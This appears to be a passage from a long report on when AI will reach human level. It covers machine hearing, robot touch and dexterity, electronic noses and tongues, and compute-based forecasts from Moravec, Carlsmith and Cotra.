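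Ryu and Yanaka also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. For volume and noise, the vectors still contained the right answer at the final layer, but the models' replies did not reflect it. For some other properties, the information faded as it passed through the language model. Some of the failure may therefore be fairly easy to fix.

Other results suggest that some models do better at comparing sounds. Liu and colleagues asked which of two sounds was louder, longer or higher in pitch, or how their positions differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.1%, compared with 74.6% for people and 26.4% for guessing.

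### Separating overlapping voices

When two people talk at once, a microphone records the sum of their sound waves. If the combined pressure at one instant is 5 units, the two voices could have contributed 2 and 3, or 9 and −4, and it's impossible to tell which from that number alone. To separate the voices, a listener or a program has to use patterns over time, such as each voice's pitch and tone, and whether each speaker's words make sense together. A second ear or microphone also helps locate each voice.

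Training software to separate voices creates a labelling problem. Suppose a program puts Anna's voice in its first output and Ben's in its second, while the answer key lists Ben first. A simple comparison would mark both outputs wrong, even if the voices were perfectly separated. In permutation-invariant training, the software tries every pairing of outputs with answers and counts only the one with the smallest error. There are two possible pairings for two voices and six for three. Xiaomi's researchers trained their model this way to locate overlapping sounds.

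Overlapping sounds still cause many errors. In simulated scenes, Xiaomi's model answered 80.6% of questions correctly when sounds did not overlap and 66.9% when they did. The table's test of overlapping speech sounds is hard for people too, perhaps because isolated sounds have no meaning to help listeners tell them apart. The test is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model would follow a dinner-table conversation.

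### Locating sounds

People locate a sound partly from small differences in its timing and loudness between the two ears. Most audio models lose these differences because their software averages the left and right channels into one before processing. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 20 recordings in which the right channel was the exact inverse of the left. People easily identified the sounds, but the models received silence because the two channels cancelled out when averaged. In other tests, some models justified their answers by referring to a car's path "in the video", although there was no video.

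Xiaomi's model keeps the left and right audio channels separate. To check that it uses both, the researchers asked whether sounds came from the left or right, then swapped the channels and asked again. On recordings from Liu and colleagues, the model was right both times for 72.6% of questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash was right both times for 10.5%, about what guessing would achieve.

But keeping the channels isn't enough. Xiaomi's model still scores 33 points below people on the questions from Kumar and colleagues, which also require understanding the scene and the conversation. In *Any Channel Count, One Token Stream* (2026), a specialised model using several channels answered 36 of 120 spatial reasoning questions correctly (30.0%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, using only one, answered 33 (27.5%).

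### Everyday sounds and music

To put three clips of an everyday event in order, a listener has to know how the event unfolds, such as a firework exploding before a window shatters, and notice small changes between the clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.5% on this task, and 99% when Liu and colleagues also supplied the uncut recording, so that the model only had to match the clips to it. They attributed 84% of the model's errors that they examined on the original task to failures of fine-grained perception, and few to a lack of knowledge.

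People also find machine noises difficult. In the study by Jin and colleagues, they scored 41.7% when asked to work out what a device does from its sound. Nearly all the models scored between 23% and 48% on the full set of questions, compared with 33% for guessing. One model, Gemma 3n, scored 97%, but the researchers suspect this is due to leaked test data.

In music, the best models outscored ordinary listeners on pitch and musical discrimination but not on rhythm. Ordinary listeners are a weak standard here because few people have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another. Kumar and colleagues also found that models trained mainly on Western music performed poorly on non-Western music.

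### Why clean speech came first

Speech read aloud is unusually well suited to machine learning. Audiobooks supply huge amounts of sound with matching text, one person speaks at a time, and a language model can fill in an unclear word from its context. But the correct text is the same whatever the loudness, mood or location, so training on transcription does little to teach a model to track them. This training may therefore have contributed to machines' weaknesses in other listening tasks.

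The scores fit this explanation. Jin and colleagues report median scores of 56% to 74% on hearing tasks where knowledge of language or word-level cues help, 31% to 42% on tasks that depend more on perception, and 28% on locating sounds. Training data for the weaker skills is also scarce. Xiaomi's researchers had to simulate about 13,000 hours of two-channel sound because few real recordings have labels for where the sounds come from.

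### Hearing and the forecasts

Hassabis did not list hearing among the problems he considers unsolved. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 six out of ten points for hearing, more than they gave it for any kind of memory.

Recent progress also makes hearing unlikely to cause a long delay. On the full test from Kumar and colleagues, the best reported score rose from 59.2% in August 2025 to 70.4% in October 2026, which cut the gap with people from almost 19 points to 7.5. At that pace, models would match the human score around the middle of 2027. This is a rough estimate based on only two scores, and an average can hide specific weaknesses.

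Those weaknesses matter more for some definitions than others. The harder Metaculus question requires a system to handle audio files in a conversation, which current models can already do to some extent. AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would have to outperform most sound engineers, whose work depends on noticing small changes in volume, pitch and echo.

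## Touch, movement, smell and taste

Cameras and microphones record enough for most everyday tasks, so machines' mistakes in sight and hearing come mainly from how they process the data. With touch, smell and taste, the sensors are poor too. Roboticists disagree about whether a household robot needs a good sense of touch to handle objects.

### What a hand feels

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, cites an estimate that the hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including around 1,000 in each fingertip. There are four main kinds:

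| Receptor | What it detects | Use when holding a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel cells | Gentle, lasting pressure | Feeling the edge of the handle |
| Meissner corpuscles | Faint vibrations from tiny slips | Noticing that the mug is starting to slide |
| Pacinian corpuscles | Fast vibrations | Feeling the mug knock against the table |
| Ruffini endings | Stretching of the skin | Feeling the mug's weight pull on the fingers |

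Muscles and tendons have their own receptors for stretch and tension, so people can tell how full a kettle is from the effort of lifting it. People also guess an object's weight from its appearance, set their grip before lifting, and quickly adjust if the guess was wrong.

Brooks points to two videos from a laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, though she can still see the matches and feel with the rest of her hand. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long to light one.

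### How sensors measure touch

The gel sensors mentioned earlier have a camera behind a soft pad, which is often marked with a pattern of dots. When an object presses on the pad, the dots move, and software compares their positions with a picture of the untouched pad. The dots spread apart under pressure and shift together under a sideways pull. If the dots at the edge of the contact stop following the object while those in the middle still do, the object is beginning to slip. The software can convert these movements into forces because the developers have measured the gel's stiffness.

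Electronic sensors can capture the fast vibrations that these cameras miss. One common design has two thin conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Their capacitance, or ability to store electric charge, is

C = εA/d

Here A is the area of the layers, d is the distance between them, and ε depends on the insulator. Squeezing the layers to half their original distance doubles the capacitance if ε stays the same. Matching a fingertip's 1,000 receptors would take about 1,000 of these cells, with their wiring, on a small pad that rubs against everything the robot picks up. A force sensor in the wrist is simpler and tougher, but it measures only the total load, so it can't show which part of a finger is in contact.

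Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that touch technology is far behind cameras, more expensive and more delicate.

### A grasp from start to finish

Picking up a mug and filling it shows where touch matters most:

1. As the hand approaches, vision estimates the position of the mug. The hand then starts to block the camera's view.
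2. On contact, touch shows which finger arrived first. If the robot misses this, that finger may push the mug away before the other one reaches it.
3. The fingers squeeze. Two fingers on opposite sides can hold the mug only if 2μN ≥ W, where N is the force from each finger, W is the mug's weight and μ measures how well the surfaces grip. A 400-gram mug weighs 3.9 newtons. If μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.9 newtons, but if the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each needs 9.8.
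4. During the lift, the hand finds out whether that force was enough. People tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second of a slip.
5. Pouring in 250 grams of coffee raises the minimum force from 3.9 to 6.4 newtons per finger, assuming that the mug is dry.
6. When the mug reaches the table, an upward force shows that it is safe to let go.

Vision helps throughout, but it is a poor guide to friction, which a little water or grease can change. A robot can avoid much of this difficulty by always squeezing hard, which works for a china mug but would crush a paper cup.

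### Brooks's case against learning from video

Several companies hope that humanoid robots will learn manual skills from recordings of people. Figure, an American robot maker, plans to use first-person video of everyday tasks. According to a news report that Brooks quotes, Tesla has workers wear five cameras while they do jobs such as folding T-shirts. Brooks argues that video alone won't make robots dexterous.

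Brooks starts from the commercial case for humanoids, which is that they are supposed to take over manual jobs without anyone redesigning the work. To do that, they must handle objects about as well as people do, and humanoid makers broadly accept this. Not all robots need that skill, since a wheeled machine with suction cups can be profitable in a warehouse. Brooks has a stake in this because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has pitched to investors who asked why it wasn't building humanoids.

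Brooks's central premise is that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text only because engineers had already found good ways to prepare the data. Speech software used methods from telephone engineering that keep what a listener needs. Image software used networks modelled on the visual systems of cats and monkeys, and language models split text into tokens. The premise is weaker for images than it was a decade ago, because the patch-based encoders in current models have less built-in structure than the networks Brooks describes and learn more from data. Even if all three successes depended on such preparation, that wouldn't prove that other kinds of data need it too.

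Brooks then argues that engineers spent a century learning to record, transmit and play back sound and pictures, but have no established way to do this with touch. Some researchers have begun to collect the missing touch data. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it, about ten centimetres from their own. As the person moves both hands together, the robot hand's touch sensors record each contact, and the person feels some of the force on the robot hand's joints.

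The argument also depends on touch being essential, and the match videos support this less than they first appear to, because the woman did light the match, just more slowly. One of Brooks's readers raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is still very different from other people's and not good enough for factory work or nursing. He added that nobody without touch could identify the right object in a bag they can't see into and pull it out. This example supports him better than the match does, because a person who can't see the objects can't make up for the lack of touch by working more slowly.

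Another reader objected that someone who suddenly loses touch is a poor model for a machine that has never had it, since the machine could learn to rely on other signals from the start. Brooks answered that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to using other sensors.

Finally, Brooks thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. Most learn a policy, a rule that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next action. People seem to follow a plan, using touch to adjust it as they go. He expects researchers to take years to work out how a machine could learn to do this, and more years to turn laboratory results into products.

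### Judging force by sight

In September 2025 Holson, who works closely with Brooks, published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as using a key and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. He chose tasks he thought would require progress beyond camera-only robots with simple grippers, and expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, had completed 11 of the 15 with robots that had no force sensors.

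Holson now says that he "wildly underestimated" such robots. He explains that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can reveal force through the way things bend. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife pushing down into the bread. This is a rougher version of a gel sensor, which also uses a camera to track how something soft changes shape. The wrist camera should work less well with hard objects, which barely deform, and it can't work inside a dark bag.

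The results in Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) undermine the broad premise that using a key or spreading peanut butter requires touch. The paper doesn't mention Brooks, and its results don't refute his narrowest claim, because the robots learned each task from demonstrations in which people controlled them remotely. The data therefore included the robots' own movements as well as video.

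The evidence on learning from video of people is less direct. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that as its models grew, they became able to transfer skills from human video to robots. But the models also train on robot data, so this doesn't show that video alone would be enough.

Developers also disagree with Brooks about the main obstacle. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) identifies it as generalisation, meaning the ability to do even a simple task in a new setting or with new objects. The company attributes much of the difficulty to a shortage of robot training data.

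### Success rates on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The most detailed evidence comes from *π0.7*, a Physical Intelligence paper by Ai, Amin and colleagues from April 2026. It describes a vision-language-action model of the same name, which turns camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions into movement commands. On most of the company's robots, the model plans one second of movement at a time, carries out the first 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, then plans again with new images. The interval between plans is longer than a person takes to react to a slipping mug. The robots have two-fingered grippers, and the model receives no touch data.

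Ai and colleagues tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, for jobs such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. The model followed a much larger share of the instructions than two earlier versions did. Because each instruction is scored separately, a robot can score well without finishing many whole chores.

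The success rate was often above 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60% to 80% for new tasks or familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. Ai and colleagues caution that they can't always tell whether a task is really new, because their dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear in it under another name.

They also compared the model with ten of the company's most experienced remote operators, who each folded a shirt three times with a pair of large industrial robot arms. The operators had never folded shirts with these arms, and the model had no laundry data from the arms. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and the model 80%. (No whole number of successes in 30 attempts gives 80.6%, so that figure must come from some other way of counting or averaging.) With only 30 human attempts, the margin of error is about 14 points. The result shows that the model can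 control the robot about as well as an expert operator. This is a lower standard than human dexterity, because a person folding the shirt by hand would almost certainly have done better than either.

Other groups' results are mixed. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on real robot arms, with ten attempts per task. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, which is two versions older than π0.7. Its task names match those in a standard simulator, so its trials were probably simulated.

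| Test | Success rate | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Holson's challenges, after training on each task (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | Not reported |
| π0.7, familiar tasks (Ai and colleagues) | Often above 90% | Not reported |
| π0.7, new tasks or new combinations of task and robot (Ai and colleagues) | 60–80% | Not reported |
| VLAct, short familiar tasks with one arm (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | 92.5% | 10 per task |
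| VLAct, longer tasks with unfamiliar objects (*Beyond Data Scaling*) | 82.5%, with credit for completed steps | 10 per task |
| π0.5, new tasks, probably simulated (*Embodied Interpretability*) | 24% | Five runs |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a robot that succeeds nine times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The developers also ran most of these tests on their own models. The 24% for π0.5 may partly reflect an older model in an unfamiliar simulator, but it is still a reason to be careful with the higher figures.

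Even an 80% success rate would be poor for a product. A household robot that did 20 jobs a day would fail at four of them, and some failures would involve broken glass or a hot pan. At 99%, it would fail about once every five days. Holson warns that a robot that has learned to handle a sock on one table might fail with a different sock, table or lighting.

In October 2025, before most of these results, Posa (2025) wrote in *Physical Learning for Robotics* that robots could not match even a toddler's dexterity, an example of what roboticists call Moravec's paradox. The claim is now harder to judge, because π0.7 can make a double espresso, which no toddler can do, while a toddler can pick up almost any small toy in any room. None of these studies measured people doing the same tasks by hand, so they lack a proper human baseline.

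The robots have now done several parts of Wozniak's coffee test, but separately. π0.7 learned to use an espresso machine from training data, and it could press the plunger of a French press without specific training. Combining these skills in a stranger's kitchen, after finding the coffee, would be much harder than any test in the table.

### What holds robots back

Robot failures that look alike can have different causes, and some come from the robot's body. Physical Intelligence's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so its robot couldn't attempt Holson's task of turning a dress shirt the right way out and hanging it up. The robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules. More training would not have fixed either problem. Brooks adds that no one has built jointed robot fingers that are strong and durable enough for ordinary industrial use.

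Training data matters too. Physical Intelligence repeated Holson's challenges with a model that had learned from images and text but not from the company's large collection of robot data, and the model completed none of them. The robot and its sensors were no worse, so the difference came from what the model had learned. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data made π0.7 much worse at new tasks, while removing a random fifth did much less harm.

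Cognition sometimes limits what a robot can do. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it did much better when a person talked it through each step, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The robot's cameras, gripper and basic movements were the same in both cases, so the missing part was knowledge of the procedure. The researchers then trained a second model on the spoken instructions. With that model giving the steps, the robot did about as well as it had with a person.

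π0.7 also partly addresses Brooks's complaint that robots don't follow plans. It works from a series of smaller goals, sometimes with pictures from a world model that predict how the scene should look a few seconds later. It doesn't use touch to adjust the plan, though, which was also part of his complaint.

These results don't show how much touch sensors would help. On its training tasks in *Embodied Interpretability*, π0.5 scored 100% at taking meat off a grill but 0% at fitting an object onto a square peg, which requires precise alignment. Better touch, sharper images or more practice might have solved the problem. A fair test would train the same model with and without touch data on identical tasks. If touch data greatly improved performance on tasks such as inserting pegs and searching bags, that would support Brooks. A gap between the two versions that shrank with more training would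 support the developers.

### Walking near people

Even with better hands, walking robots would still be a safety risk. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step, while most walking robots stay upright by using powerful motors to make fast corrections. When a robot falls anyway, its legs can swing hard into whatever is nearby.

Size makes this worse. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and Brooks calculates that it needs eight times the energy to balance. Its fall could release about 16 times as much energy as the smaller robot's, because the heavier body also falls from twice the height. So even if a small humanoid seems harmless, that is little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized robot that is walking.

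Holson prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which don't fall over when they lose power. They couldn't climb stairs, but much household work is on one floor. None of the definitions of human level requires legs as such.

### Electronic noses and tongues

The human nose has about 400 types of odour receptor. Most respond to many molecules, and the brain recognises a smell from the pattern of responses across all the receptors. An electronic nose works in a similar way with far fewer sensors. In one common type of sensor, gas reacts with oxygen on a heated metal-oxide film and changes the film's electrical resistance.

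A simplified example shows why the number of sensors matters. Suppose one sensor's reading is 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts of two gases. A reading of 4 could mean two units of the first gas or four units of the second. A second sensor with a reading of a + 3b would distinguish these cases, showing 2 in the first and 12 in the second. If a third gas might be present, two sensors are no longer enough. Coffee gives off hundreds of volatile compounds, so a handful of sensors can't identify them all.

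Electronic noses therefore work best on narrow questions, such as whether a known kind of fish has spoiled. Developers train the software on examples of each answer, and it doesn't need to identify the molecules that caused the pattern. Humidity and ageing can change the readings, so a device that works well in one factory may need retraining in another.

An electronic tongue uses electrodes with different coatings, which produce different voltages or currents in a liquid. It can distinguish batches of juice or wine by their chemistry, but "sweet" and "bitter" describe human experience, so developers have to match its readings to people's ratings to predict those tastes. Flavour is harder to predict because it combines taste and smell. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure how well a system combines each set of senses, and flavour would be an obvious case.

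### Predicting a smell from a molecule

The best-known advance in machine smell predicts a molecule's odour from its structure, without using a sensor. In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception* (2023), Lee, Mayhew and colleagues trained a neural network on about 5,000 molecules that perfume and flavour experts had described with words such as "fruity" or "musty". The network represents a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and chemical bonds as links. It repeatedly updates the numbers describing each atom using those of its neighbours, combines them into one vector for the whole molecule, and predicts which odour words apply. Molecules with similar smells have vectors that are close together, so the researchers call the space of vectors a map.

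In a test of the network, 15 trained people smelled 400 molecules that were not in its training data and rated each one for 55 odour words. For 53% of the molecules, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's rating was. This was a strong result, because molecules with similar structures can smell quite different. One form of carvone, for instance, smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway.

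But the comparison favours the network in one respect. People differ in how they perceive smells and use words, and a model trained on many descriptions will tend to predict the average. It can therefore be closer to the average than one panellist is without being better at smelling.

The network also receives the molecule's structure as input, so it doesn't have to detect the molecule itself. A machine smelling a cup of coffee would first have to identify the molecules in the air and measure how much of each is present. It would then have to predict their combined smell, which isn't the sum of the separate smells. One component can mask another, and some smell different at different concentrations. Indole, for example, is floral when faint and foul when strong.

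Researchers have since worked on these problems. In the DREAM Olfactory Mixtures Prediction Challenge, teams tried to predict how similar two mixtures would smell to people. Osmo, a company that grew out of the odour-map research, announced in 2024 that it had analysed the scent of a plum and recreated it elsewhere. This was the company's own demonstration, and it relied on laboratory equipment for identifying chemicals that is much larger and slower than a nose.

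All three limits apply to smell. Cheap sensors can't separate complex mixtures, and training data is limited because people have to smell and describe each sample. Interpretation is also a problem, because detecting a burnt smell is of little use if the robot doesn't then check the stove.

### Dates for robots and for the other senses

Brooks and Holson give the clearest forecasts for physical work. In September 2025, Brooks predicted that humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity would not be used profitably for more than ten years, so not until after 2035. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect robots to match people at manual work within decades. He does expect many machines to be called humanoids by about 2040, but he thinks they will have wheels, varying numbers of arms and often simple grippers.

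Holson used to think that home robots were at least 15 years away. After Physical Intelligence's results, he cut this to at least six years, or about 2032. These are lower limits rather than medians, so his most likely date could be much later. He points out that Waymo was testing self-driving cars on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. The same 15-year delay after the demonstrations of late 2025 would put home robots at around 2040.

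The two forecasts are compatible because Holson's home robot could have wheels, while Brooks's ten years apply to humanoids. Brooks also reports investors and enthusiasts predicting much earlier dates, with some expecting humanoids to take over most human jobs within two years, by about September 2027. Success rates of 60% to 80% on new tasks make that very unlikely.

These results are more encouraging for the harder Metaculus question (median October 2032) than for HLMI (median 2042), which sets a far higher standard for manual work. The Metaculus question only requires a robot to assemble one model car.

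Brooks and Holson forecast useful robots, but neither gives a date for touch sensors as good as human skin. The major surveys and forecasting questions described earlier give no separate dates for human-level smell or taste. HLMI covers both, but a respondent who gives 2042 as its date may not have considered either sense.

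## The argument from computing power

Brooks and Holson date useful robots by judging how long particular engineering problems will take. A different kind of forecast skips those problems and compares the computing power of machines with that of the brain. It has three premises:

1. The brain does a finite amount of computing, and researchers can estimate how much.
2. Hardware trends show when affordable computers will reach that amount.
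3. Once computers have that much power, they will soon perform at human level.

If all three assumptions hold, the same forecast date applies to sight, hearing, touch, movement and reasoning, because the brain does the computing for all of them.

### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose the retina because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do similar work. His calculation has four steps:

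1. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
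4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and ordinary chess programs need about 16,000 instructions for each one. Its speed was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth of the power, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

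The last step of the calculation is the most doubtful, since it assumes that all nervous tissue does the same amount of computing for its size. Moravec's own figures are 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of size would put the brain's computing power at 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate.

### From computing power to a date

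In 1998 the largest supercomputers could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and Moravec saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person. So he asked when about $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS.

AI programs typically ran on about 500 MIPS at the time, so computers had to become 200,000 times as powerful, which takes about 17.6 doublings. The date depends on how fast the doublings come:

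| Time to double | When Moravec observed this rate | Year of 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 2016 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 2024 |
| 2 years | Decades after the Second World War | 2033 |

Moravec's own forecast was the 2020s. The table is only a rough reconstruction, because 500 MIPS may have cost more than $1,000 in 1998, but it shows that errors in the brain estimate change the date less than one might expect. If matching the brain took only a hundredth as much computing, the date would be 6.6 doublings, or 7 to 13 years, earlier.

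Moravec supported the third premise with the history of AI. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had little money and kept working with about 1 MIPS. When their computers began to improve in the 1990s, programs started to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles. Vision programs needed about 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 to follow a road and 10,000 to find objects in clutter.

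This is good evidence that weak computers held AI back, but not as good evidence that powerful ones are enough, because the methods changed too. Moravec observed that programs on faster machines learned from examples instead of following rules people had written. He also allowed for some delay after the hardware arrived, since he expected machines to match the hardest human abilities within half a century, or by about 2048.

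### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible". A chess-playing robot, for example, can choose a move more easily than it can pick up the piece. Moravec is better known for this observation, now called Moravec's paradox.

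He explained this by evolution. Animals have been improving at sensing and moving for up to a billion years, so people do these things well without effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because they are still bad at it.

Moravec's paradox fits his hardware argument. If seeing and moving use much of the brain's computing power, machines will match people at those skills later than at arithmetic or chess. Moravec compared growing computer power to a flood that first covers lowlands such as arithmetic, then foothills such as chess, and finally peaks such as walking, hand-eye coordination and social interaction.

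The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. With those tasks left out, any sample will seem to show a paradox. This is a fair criticism of the paradox as a general law. It matters less for human-level AI, because a machine can match people without doing things they can't do, such as predicting share prices.

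Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Symbolic reasoning programs did well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. Open-ended reasoning requires common sense, which may depend on the same evolutionarily old machinery that animals use to perceive and move, in which case reasoning was never a separate and easy skill.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, tries to correct the explanation. Age alone can't make a skill hard for machines, since basic communication is old and computers exchange data far faster than people talk. Erdil proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old *and* made a large difference to survival, so that natural selection favored improvements to it strongly and for a long time. He also suggests that such skills look easy because nearly everyone is good at them, and people judge difficulty by how much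 the best performers stand out.

On this view, AI should automate software engineering and the abstract parts of research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected almost the opposite, naming computer and mathematical work as the most likely to be automated last.

Training explains the results on hearing better than evolution does, although they seem to support Erdil. Machines transcribe clear speech very well, and language is recent, but several models couldn't tell whether a voice was getting louder, which is surely an ancient skill. However, a few lines of ordinary code can measure loudness, so the task is hard only for models whose training did little to reward it.

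### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, made a broader estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. He measured computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers. A FLOP is close enough to one of Moravec's instructions for rough comparisons.

Carlsmith relies mainly on estimates of the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the same tasks. In Erdil's simple version, the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 1 to 100 signals a second. If every signal counts as about one operation, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second. Carlsmith finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough "given the right software".

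Moravec's 10¹⁴ falls inside this range, but Carlsmith gives less weight to scaling up from the retina. The retina differs from the rest of the brain, and nobody is sure how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some newer models of retinal neurons suggest a higher figure than Moravec's.

Physics limits how much computing the brain can do. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can do in a second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this reasoning conclusive, but he gives less than a 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP a second.

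The first premise therefore looks sound, although the plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. The second has largely come true. In 2020, Nvidia's V100 chip cost around $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, while Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith warns that a machine would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

### The lifetime and evolution anchors

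Running a human-level program requires having the program as well as enough computing power. In machine learning, developers produce the program by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. One image model that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec foresaw large factory computers that would train robots' software and copy it to each machine, but his date depended only on the computing power needed to run that software.

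*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) instead estimated the cost of training transformative AI (TAI), which Cotra says could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. TAI doesn't have to match people across all the senses, and she considers the possibility that the model would work mainly with language. She compared the training it would need with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors.

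The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does while a child grows into a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, the total is

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra did not think 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. Existing models learned much more slowly than people, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. Babies may start with useful expectations from evolution, for example about faces and solid objects. She therefore raised the anchor about a thousandfold, a factor she called somewhat arbitrary. She raised it again because companies could already afford training runs across much of the range below the new figure and had not produced transformative AI.

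The evolution anchor is the total computation done by the brains of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at once for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Her other main estimates assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computing per second as the brain and needs roughly one practice attempt for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each attempt lasts a year (3 × 10⁷ seconds) and the model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, training takes about 10³⁸ FLOP. Shorter attempts require much less computation.

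| Anchor | Median FLOP to train transformative AI | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, attempts of about half a minute | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the genome has bytes) | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, attempts of about nine hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, attempts of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
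| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

These figures assume the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then allowed for better algorithms, cheaper hardware and higher spending, and gave 2052 as the median year when someone could afford the training.

The probabilities are personal judgements, and the range is so wide that the choice of anchor matters more than any calculation within one. Erdil offers a reason to prefer the lifetime anchor. At one byte for each synapse, a brain holds about 100 million megabytes, while the human genome holds less than 1,000, so the genome can't contain a trained brain. Evolution instead produced a design for a brain that learns within one lifetime. The evolution anchor is still relevant, because engineers have to find a design that learns as well as the brain does.

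Finding a way to match human cognition probably won't take 10⁴¹ FLOP, Cotra's estimate of the computing done by all animals' brains over the course of evolution. Cotra points out that nothing pushed natural selection to save computing, and that luck often decided which animals survived. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft*, took less computing than she estimates all animals' brains did in one second of evolution.

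### Training runs and human lifetimes

Training has since far exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column divides each estimate by 10²⁴.

| Model | Training FLOP | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 |
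| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

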